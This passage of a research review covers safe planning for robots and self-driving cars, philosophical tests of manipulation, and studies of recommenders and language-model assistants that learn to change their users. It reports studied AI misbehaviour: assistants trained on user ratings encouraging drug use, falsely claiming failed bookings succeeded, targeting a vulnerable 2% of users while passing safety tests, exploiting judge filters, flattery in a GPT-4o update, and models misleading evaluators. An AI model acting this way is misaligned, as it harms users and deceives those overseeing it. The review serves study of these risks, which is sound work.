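where $x'$ is the next state and $\mathcal{U}_H$ is the set of human actions that the car guards against. $V(x)$ is the largest margin that the car can guarantee to keep from that point on, whatever the person does. While it is comfortably above zero, the ordinary planner drives. When it gets close to zero, the backup takes over and chooses the action with the best worst-case margin. This is usually less restrictive than avoiding everywhere a person could reach, because it takes into account that the car can also react.

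Ignoring reaction time, a car moving at 2 meters per second that brakes at 4 meters per second squared stops in half a meter. It can edge forward until it is half a meter from the next lane and still stop before entering it, whatever the driver in that lane does. At 10 meters per second, it would need 12.5 meters to stop. Edging forward slowly lets the car test whether the driver is paying attention while it can still stop in time.

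If $\mathcal{U}_H$ contains everything a person could physically do, the backup may still intervene too often. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* (2026), which uses such a calculation for indoor robots, acknowledges that treating people as adversaries can make a robot overly conservative. In *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025), designers limit how far the robot assumes a person might depart from expected behavior, and the robot prepares for the worst case within those limits. The protection then depends on whether real people stay within them.

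In Tian and colleagues' method, the car adjusts the limits as it drives. It estimates whether the human driver is leading or following and how well either role explains the driver's behavior ($\beta$). It ignores paths that are very unlikely under this model and guards against the rest. If the driver fits neither role, the estimate of $\beta$ falls, almost every path becomes plausible, and the backup returns to guarding against the full worst case.

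The researchers simulated 20 encounters for each type of driver in a roundabout and on a highway. In the roundabout, the adjustable backup took over about a fifth as often as the full worst-case backup when the driver behaved as the model expected, and almost as often as the full backup when a distracted driver never reacted. There were no collisions with either backup, whatever the type of driver. Without the confidence estimate, 25% of roundabout encounters with the distracted driver ended in a collision. When the system used the confidence estimate with a human model that ignored the car, there were no collisions, but the backup took over about as often as the full worst-case one, even with a cooperative driver.

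In these tests, the confidence estimate prevented the collisions and the game model prevented most of the unnecessary interventions. The sample is small, so even with no collisions in 20 encounters, the true rate could be as high as 14%. Tian and colleagues also applied the method to 200 recorded encounters between human drivers and found that even the least cautious version of the backup was more cautious than the drivers.

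### Influence with a way out

*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) describes a robot that influences people only while it can still avoid harming them. A conditional predictor estimates how a person might respond to the robot's plan, and the safety calculation uses the most harmful of the likely responses. The robot can reach for a bottle to make someone take a mug instead, but only if it could still avoid a collision if they reached for the bottle too.

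The tests used two simulated arms reaching for objects on a table, one representing a person and the other the robot. The simulated person normally chose a different type of object than the robot did. Each method had 1,000 trials.

| Robot's method | Trials with a collision | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 28.5% | 3.5 |
| Full worst case | 1.4% | 2.6 |
| Likely actions, ignoring the robot's plan | 1.5% | 2.5 |
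| Likely responses to the robot's plan | 1.9% | 1.9 |

Modeling influence cut the time by about a quarter. The small differences in collisions among the three safety methods could be due to chance. Even the worst-case method had collisions, probably because it approximated the solution with neural networks, so its theoretical guarantee no longer held exactly.

The researchers then changed the person's behavior without updating the robot's predictor. With a stubborn person who never switched objects, the collision rate was 1.8%. With an adversarial person who always went for whichever object the robot seemed to be targeting, it rose to 3.8%. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance. It happened because the robot guards only against responses that its predictor rates as likely, and this person chose others. A predictor with the flaw that Tang and colleagues describe would make the same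 mistake with an ordinary driver, because it would rule out the possibility that the driver won't yield.

A person can also keep the robot from forming a correct belief. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, gives the example of a car that doesn't know whether someone crossing the road is on foot, moving at up to 2 meters per second, or on a Segway, moving at up to 8. The car stops guarding against a possibility it considers less than 20% likely. If it wrongly rules out the Segway, it prepares for only a quarter of the person's top speed. In simulation, an adversary learned to move in ways that kept the car unsure.

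Hu proposes certifying the backup, and relying on it, only when the car's inferences are likely to be reliable. The certificate comes from simulated trials. If 459 trials in a row end safely, for example, engineers can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about 4.6 million trials without a failure. The certificate also assumes that real people behave like the simulated ones, and that assumption is in doubt.

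### What crash records leave out

Driverless taxis now provide far more data than any of these experiments. Waymo has found that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

The crash comparison is good evidence that the cars are safer overall on the roads where they drove, although it comes from the company itself. It is much weaker evidence about how well they model people. A driverless car also doesn't get drunk, fall asleep or look at a phone, and other drivers may avoid crashes by making room for it. A car that waits too long at every merge can still have an excellent crash record, so such a comparison can't reveal underconfidence.

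An overall crash rate can also hide overconfidence in particular maneuvers. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, 2 of them while merging. If driverless cars had 20 over the same distance, 4 of them while merging, they would have 80% fewer crashes overall but twice as many while merging. A single incident can also be hard to interpret. A driverless car that tried to drive around police cars holding back traffic might have mispredicted what the officers would do or failed to recognize a roadblock.

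The study of conditional prediction by Tolstaya and colleagues shows that Waymo has researched such models, not that its taxis use them.

A driving network can score well and still predict other vehicles' movements poorly. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained driving networks on a public Waymo dataset and tested them in a simulator. They applied simple classifiers to each network's internal activity to read its predictions of where nearby vehicles would go. The networks drove better with more training data, but in near-collisions they often registered the critical vehicle too late. Correcting the mistaken predictions inside a network shifted its plan toward a safer path. When the researchers removed other vehicles at random, which should have made driving easier, the networks drove worse, apparently because they had come to rely on vehicles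 that didn't matter.

A company could test its human model more directly by recording, before each merge, the model's estimate of the probability that the driver will yield. If drivers yield in only 90% of the merges where the model predicted 99%, the model is overconfident, even if the backup prevented every crash. Underconfidence is harder to measure this way because when the car waits, the company can't observe whether the driver would have yielded.

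## When planning around a person's reactions becomes manipulation

A self-driving car with an accurate model of human drivers could avoid every crash and still get through traffic by frightening other drivers into making room. Whether this is manipulation depends on whether manipulation must be covert or must bypass a person's judgment, and philosophers disagree about both conditions.

Three cases show where the definitions differ. In one, the car from the merge example pulls in front of a driver, who has to yield or crash. In another, a car edges toward the lane to signal that it plans to merge, then waits to see what the driver does. The third comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well, even if she later asks for junk food. The assistant's designers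 trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. It soothes her, and she goes back to fast food and gives the assistant high ratings.

### Four tests for manipulation

The best-known test is whether the influence has a hidden aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an influential version by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. By this test the merging car doesn't manipulate anyone, because the driver can see what it is doing and why. The edging car doesn't either, unless it is bluffing to make the driver back off. The assistant does manipulate Alice, because she takes its reassurance as advice about her health and doesn't know it chose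 those words for their effect on her ratings.

A merge done openly can still be wrong. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) calls an influence persuasion when the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion when the person knows about it but doesn't agree. A driver who brakes because the only alternative is a crash is closer to being coerced than manipulated.

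Manipulation can also happen in the open. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, cites the example of a father who keeps telling his daughter how frightened her parents will be if she visits New York, until she feels guilty enough to cancel the trip. Klenk argues that manipulators are indifferent to whether their methods give people good reasons to act. (Klenk first called this carelessness, but explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word wrongly suggested laziness.) The soothing assistant fits this description because it would use the same words whether or not Alice had any reason to feel reassured. But the definition may be too broad. A planner that maximizes reward is indifferent to people's reasons unless its designers include them in the reward, so even the edging car might count as manipulative.

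Telling Alice how the assistant works might not be enough either. Klenk argues in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (2023) that revealing what influences an algorithm's output can itself be manipulative.

A test of whether someone's judgment was bypassed gives a different result for the merging car. A car that edges forward gives the other driver a chance to see it, recognize the danger and use good judgment in braking, whereas a car that suddenly cuts in makes the driver brake by reflex. The assistant works on Alice's feelings, but graphic warnings about smoking also work on people's feelings and don't seem manipulative. The encyclopedia entry describes the philosopher Robert Noggle's answer, that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. Being calm about a real danger falls short of those standards, so soothing Alice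 is manipulative if her worries are justified and fine if they are exaggerated. An assistant that seeks only her satisfaction will soothe her in both cases.

Harm is a poor test of manipulation, although it matters for other reasons. Even if the car hides nothing when it merges, the driver ends up 1 worse off than if the car had waited. Conversely, a surgeon might say an operation has a 90% survival rate, instead of a 10% fatality rate, to steer a patient toward the best treatment. That may be manipulative even though the patient benefits.

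*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) also separates whether an influence is manipulative from whether it is wrong. In the experiment, 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice, and in some conditions the chatbot had a hidden incentive that was either harmful or helpful. Scores from existing automated methods for detecting manipulative tactics didn't correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. A company that screens only for such tactics could miss the conversations that change people's beliefs most.

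The remaining test is whether the person would endorse the influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking them. For example, a social network could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how their habits have changed. Most drivers would probably endorse a car that takes its turn to merge, or one that edges forward to warn them, but not one that picks them out because they give way easily. Alice's answer depends on when somebody asks, because she would object before the assistant soothes her but approves afterward.

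| Test | Car that merges | Car that edges forward | Assistant that soothes Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim | Not manipulative | Not manipulative unless it is bluffing | Manipulative |
| Bypassed judgment | Manipulative if the driver brakes by reflex | Not manipulative | Manipulative if her worries are justified |
| Harm | Small loss to the driver | Little or none | Depends on her health |
| Lack of endorsement | Depends on whose turn it was | Most drivers would endorse it | She objects before, approves after |

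Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation can cover every case. Shlomo Cohen, for example, treats it as a matter of degree, with several features that can each be present or absent. But Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, argue that organizations can't measure whether AI agents comply with limits without explicit criteria for when behavior becomes harmful. Endorsement is probably the easiest of the four tests to turn into such a criterion, because a company can survey its users, though an AI agent may be able to change their answers.

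### Influence without a human model

Going back to the obstacle view doesn't solve the problem. A planner with a fixed forecast can't choose an action for its effect on people, but its developers can still select for such effects without knowing it. Suppose a company tests ten versions of the planner, each with a different following distance, and keeps the one with the shortest trips. That version may be the one that scares drivers out of the way, even though neither the engineers nor the software modeled a driver's fear.

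*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the same problem in news recommenders. Designers often assume that each user is an independent draw from a fixed population, which is a statistical way of treating people as noise. A recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning what users like, by making their interests more predictable, or by driving away the users it finds hard to predict. The designers want the first, but a score based on accuracy rewards all three equally.

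The researchers built simple tests of whether a learning system finds such shortcuts. In one, a learner cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in that round and raises it by 1 in the next. The researchers set the learner to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, it has found a way to gain by changing its own future circumstances.

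Ordinary learners almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, although none of them planned ahead. Learners that happened to cooperate scored higher because they benefited from their own cooperation in the previous round, so the training method copied them.

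Some learners failed the test without population-based training. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last action, so it mostly compared cooperating after cooperating, worth 0, with defecting after defecting, worth −0.5.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing people an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users came back less often if the top article didn't interest them. Recommenders trained with population-based training became accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Above 60% accuracy, they caused larger changes than equally accurate ordinary recommenders. The researchers tried moving each learner between copies of the environment so that it couldn't benefit from the changes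 it made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

The simulation shows that a recommender can gain by changing its users even when no part of it represents them as agents. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers wrote the rules for how articles changed users.

#### Recommenders that plan ahead

The incentive is more direct when a recommender maximizes its total reward over many steps. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) analyzed this with a causal diagram, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues adapt. Each recommendation affects the user's next state, which affects how much reward later recommendations earn, so the system can raise its total by changing the user. It may not act on this incentive, since it may lack the data or the capacity to discover how.

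One proposed safeguard is to compare how users' preferences change with a recommender to how they would have changed without it. Carroll et al. (2022) tried to estimate these "natural shifts" in preferences. The baseline is hard to define, because the alternative could be a chronological feed, random posts, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. Natural shifts can also be bad, since some people would become more polarized even without the recommender.

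Evidence from real platforms is suggestive but limited. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what appeared in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. This shows that selecting posts can affect people, but researchers chose the changes, so it doesn't show that a recommender would find them by itself. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that companies have had to deliberately rank angry posts and clickbait lower. We would expect this if recommenders had learned to exploit such posts, but the posts could also spread for other reasons, and outsiders rarely get enough access to check.

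### When the AI can change the reward function

In the merge example, the car changes what the driver does but not what the driver wants. The 2024 paper by Carroll, Foote and colleagues covers machines that can change both. The standard model of sequential decisions, a Markov decision process, has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function. The paper replaces the fixed function with a family of functions $R_\theta$, one for each state of mind $\theta$ that the person could be in. The AI's action $a_t$ affects the person's next state of mind as well as the next state of the world:

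$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

A state of mind includes anything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same event can get a high score from one state of mind and a low score from another, so the designer has to decide which one does the scoring. The obvious choice is the person's state of mind at each step, which the paper calls real-time reward:

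$$U_{RT} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps the AI plans for. Recommenders that maximize total clicks come close to this objective, because each click reflects the user's interests at that moment.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first exposure at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later exposure at +100. Over $H$ steps, the total is

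$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

Doing nothing scores 0. Influencing Bob also scores 0 over two steps, but it scores more over any longer horizon, reaching 800 over ten steps. The AI doesn't need to be hostile to Bob to do this, because it is maximizing his own evaluations.

A theorem in the paper generalizes this result. Suppose a person has two possible reward functions and the AI can permanently switch one for the other. If the average reward per step can be higher after the switch than without it, making the switch becomes optimal over a long enough horizon, no matter how much reward is lost in the process. For example, if Bob scored later exposures at only +5, converting him would still increase total reward over more than 21 steps.

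Shortening the horizon removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait earns an immediate click but makes users trust the recommender less later. An AI that looks only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can account for the lost trust. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait.

#### Why initial preferences can trap a person

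An alternative is to score every step by the preferences the person had at the start. Bob would then score every exposure at −100, so the AI would leave him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI shows him conspiracy theories at every step. If he happens to lose interest, it converts him back, because it still scores each step by his initial preferences. The paper calls this lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again each month may not help, since the AI will have kept him wanting more conspiracy theories.

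An AI that follows a person's initial preferences can also push them into a life they dislike. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but if he becomes one, he will hate it and score each step at −10. An AI that follows his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it, however unhappy he is.

### Eight objectives and their failures

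Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight ways to choose the preferences that judge the AI.

| Objective | How it judges the AI | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by preferences at that step | Converts Bob if the horizon is longer than two steps |
| Final reward | Every step by preferences at the end | Converts Bob even if the horizon is one step |
| Initial reward | Every step by preferences at the start | Locks people in and can make Derek miserable |
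| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the preferences the person would have had without the AI | Still pushes Derek into poetry, and can't credit the AI for improving on natural change |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but preferences must change exactly as they would without the AI | Rules out helpful influence and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Only the current step, by current preferences | Chooses clickbait and is less capable |
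| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set, and it can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | The AI must do at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the person could reach | Often leaves only inaction |

Final reward is the most permissive of these. If the AI converts Bob, the new Bob scores the first exposure at +100 too, so the AI receives $100H$ with no penalty for overriding his original wishes. This is also the objective that rewards the assistant for soothing Alice. Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider it similar to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

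ParetoUD stands for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. For every set of preferences $\theta$ that the person could have, it requires

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

where $\pi$ is the AI's policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing, and $EU_\theta$ is the total expected reward as judged by $\theta$. Among the policies that meet this condition, the AI must choose one that can't be improved for any $\theta$ without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, his original preferences reject every exposure, so the AI does nothing.

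Doing nothing is harder to define than the formula implies. If Alice asks whether a symptom is serious and the assistant refuses to answer, the refusal itself may worry or reassure her. The formalism also assumes that the person's possible states of mind are known. A real assistant would have to infer them from what the person types, and could miss one in which the person would object.

### Replies to the impossibility of a single objective

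One reply is that people have a single true reward function, which takes their state of mind as an input. Carroll, Foote and colleagues answer that this doesn't settle how the function should weigh one state of mind against another. The simplest version scores each step by the person's current state of mind. This is the same as real-time reward, so the AI would still convert Bob. A more ambitious version would use what Bob would want if he were fully informed and free of bias, but nobody can put him in that condition to find out what he would want.

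Separating beliefs from preferences helps in some cases. Bob's change of mind presumably depends on false beliefs, so a designer could judge the AI by what he would want if his beliefs were accurate. This helps less with Alice if she knows the risks of fast food and has stopped caring about them.

We also can't tell from the numbers which changes are good. Suppose a music student hates the first lesson (−100) and enjoys every later one (+100 each). The calculation is the same as for Bob, but most people would approve of the teacher. An AI that followed ParetoUD would never give the first lesson, because it goes against the student's original preferences.

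Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD is so conservative that it would often recommend inaction in practice. Carroll, Foote and colleagues make the same criticism of their own proposal. The objection is less serious for ordinary requests. Every version of Alice would want the right answer when she asks for a train time, so an assistant could follow ParetoUD and still be useful. The objection is strongest for teaching, therapy and health advice, where changing the person is often the purpose.

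Their alternative is to let the AI pursue the person's estimated well-being within limits on how it changes them. One limit is inner coherence, which keeps down the conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. Another is reflective endorsement:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\, \theta_T) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\tau$ is everything that happened, $\theta_T$ is the person's final set of preferences, and $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how much the person, looking back, would rather it had gone differently. The designer chooses the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

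Neither limit protects Alice. Once the assistant has soothed her, she no longer feels a conflict between fast food and her health, so her preferences are more coherent than before. She also endorses what happened when she looks back. Reflective endorsement has the same main flaw as final reward, because the AI can shape the preferences used to judge it. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on distorted beliefs, and most of the protection in a case like hers would have to come from those limits.

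Asking people both before and after would help more. Alice and Bob object beforehand, while the music student agrees to the lessons despite expecting to dislike the first one. The student wants to become someone who enjoys playing, which is a preference about preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that their formalism can't express such preferences directly. Asking twice would also rule out some good changes. For example, a bigot might refuse to hear an argument that they would later have been glad to have heard. Companies may also avoid asking questions whose answers would cost them money.

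Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that there may be no single best objective for people whose preferences change, but that designers may not need one. People often help friends who change their minds, usually in ways that both consider acceptable, without a theory of which of the friend's preferences should count. Similarly, social choice theorists have proved that no voting rule can have every desirable property, yet countries still hold elections and most voters accept the results.

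The comparison with friends is encouraging, but it leaves out some of the reasons we trust friends. A friend usually gains little from changing what someone wants, and other people can notice and object. An assistant may have millions of users, and the company behind it may earn more if they become easier to please. Designers can reasonably aim for acceptable trade-offs, but the company that profits from the influence shouldn't be the only one to decide what is acceptable.

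## How language-model assistants influence their users

Alice's soothing assistant was hypothetical. Showing that real assistants act like it requires evidence for three claims: that language models can change what people believe and do, that training rewards them for it, and that the assistants people use every day do it. Large experiments support the first claim. Much of the evidence for the second comes from simulated users, and few studies have tested the third directly.

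### When the user's next move enters the reward

To turn a language model into an assistant, developers use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. In the simplest version, they score one reply at a time:

$$J_{\text{single}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x, y)\,\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the assistant's policy, $x$ is a prompt from a fixed collection $D$, $y$ is the reply and $r$ is its score. The score often comes from a preference model, a network that predicts which replies people will like. The next prompt comes from $D$ regardless of the reply, so what a user does after reading the reply can't affect the score.

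Developers can also score whole conversations:

$$J_{\text{conv}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(h_t, y_t)\Big], \qquad x_{t+1} \sim P_{\text{user}}(\cdot \mid h_t, y_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the conversation up to turn $t$, and $P_{\text{user}}$ gives the probability of each message the user might send next. If the users are simulated, $P_{\text{user}}$ is a human model that serves the same purpose as the driver's response in the merge. The assistant can now raise its total score by changing what the user does next.

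Suppose a user is wondering whether to start smoking. If the assistant gives careful advice, the user rates that reply 0.6 and the next one 0.6 as well. If it encourages smoking, the user rates that reply only 0.5, but then tries a cigarette, enjoys it and rates the next reply 0.9. Training on single replies therefore favors careful advice (0.6 to 0.5), while training on the total over both turns favors encouragement (1.4 to 1.2).

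Training on single replies can still reward flattery, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. A model usually has no information about the paid annotators who score its replies, so it can learn only what pleases them on average. When users give the ratings, their messages show what kind of people they are, so the model can learn what pleases each kind of user.

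Companies can also reward engagement, such as likes and shares. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a recommender trained this way. One model predicts how a particular user would react to each of several items, and a second model chooses what to show. The first is a conditional predictor, like the ones for traffic, but the system also turns its predictions into rewards for training the second. If the first model wrongly predicts that someone will like an item, the second learns to show it.

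### Training an assistant on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test of what an assistant learns from user ratings, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and rarely behaved badly, in four settings.

| Setting | The user's situation | Replies per conversation | What the model learned |
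|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | 1 | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | 2 | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | 2 | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | 1 | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

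Other language models simulated the users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated the replies in three settings, and GPT-4o-mini rated them in the advice setting, where Llama wasn't realistic enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 128,000 opening situations. In each round of training, the researchers collected conversations, marked the best-rated with a thumbs-up and the worst-rated with a thumbs-down, and updated the assistant to produce more conversations like the best-rated and fewer like the worst-rated.

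Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Two of the four settings end after a single reply, so the model learned to encourage drug use and flatter political opinions from the rating of that reply alone, without any reward for what the user did later. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with conversations of one or two steps. But training was unstable at that length, so this is weak evidence that longer conversations are no worse.

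#### Targeting the vulnerable 2%

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. This is plausible when the assistant lies about a booking, because no user can see that the tool failed, but less so in therapy, where many people would value hard truths. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into a vulnerable group, whose background details implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and an independent group that gave sensible ratings.

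Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still targeted these users when the background details didn't say they were gullible.

One reason for this is the reward. Suppose everyone rates the reply they prefer at +1 and the other at −1, and only the 2% of users who are vulnerable prefer encouragement. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of $0.98 - 0.02 = 0.96$, encouraging everyone earns −0.96, and giving each group the reply it prefers earns 1. Targeting gains only 0.04 per conversation, but nothing in the reward penalizes it. The self-driving car that nudged toward other drivers also sorted people into types, but it backed off from the distracted ones.

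Ordinary safety tests can miss this behavior. A model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. When a model trained with 10% vulnerable users could write out private reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

#### How the attempted fixes fared

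The researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This barely reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the flattery and toxicity tests. A developer relying on those tests would have thought the fix had worked.

They then had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before each round of training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

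In the therapy and politics settings, the judge identified most of the harmful replies. The model still learned to produce them, because the judge missed borderline replies and training built on those. Training exploits the judge's errors, much as a planner tends to exploit errors in its human model.

#### From simulated ratings to real ones

The researchers decided how the simulated users would rate harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit people who reward bad advice, if such people exist, but it doesn't show how many there are. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, because users who make the harmful choice always have a good experience. Two-turn conversations also leave out later consequences, such as a user arriving at the airport without a ticket.

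*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found similar pressure in other tasks when models were trained to compete for sales, votes and attention from simulated audiences. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. These increases occurred even when the researchers explicitly told the models to stay truthful.

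Some evidence also comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues. In that study, training on human feedback led models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions. The feedback came from evaluators rather than from users seeking help for themselves.

Users also seem to give high ratings to some of the behavior that worries researchers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. (Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.) Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. A preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless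 replies also sometimes scored a riskier reply above a less risky one.

This finding is a correlation, and people who rely heavily on an assistant may simply give higher ratings. Together with the simulations, it is still fairly strong evidence that training on ratings can reward flattery and dependence. The evidence that such training teaches models to target vulnerable people comes only from simulated users so far.

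### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model's sycophancy, meaning its tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

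The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. On April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose, for example, that a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main reward and 2 points higher on user ratings. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering reply loses by $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, it wins by $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$, even though the users and the meaning of their ratings are the same.

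Before OpenAI released the update, the automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to release the update based on the favorable user data. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused "too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

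User ratings were used both as a reward in training and as a reason to release the model. Removing them from the reward wouldn't have been enough to prevent flattery, because releasing the version users like best can also select for it.

OpenAI's account of the update is the best public evidence that a deployed assistant became more flattering at least partly because of how its developers trained it. The evidence is incomplete because OpenAI made several changes at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. The company also didn't report how the update affected what people believed or did.

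### How far a persuasive model can move people

In most persuasion experiments, researchers tell a model which position to argue for, so the results show how persuasive it can be when instructed, whether or not its training rewards persuasion. The strongest test, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something nonpolitical.

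| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours, and earned bonuses that depended on how persuasive they were compared with the AI. For the coached round, they could study what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

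The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People couldn't reliably tell when their partner was making things up.

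The AI changed behavior as well as opinions. In a separate experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behavior.

Most of the change faded. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers found no detectable effect on a new donation. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

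Part of AI's advantage in persuasion may come from people's beliefs about machines. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, so arguing with it seemed pointless.

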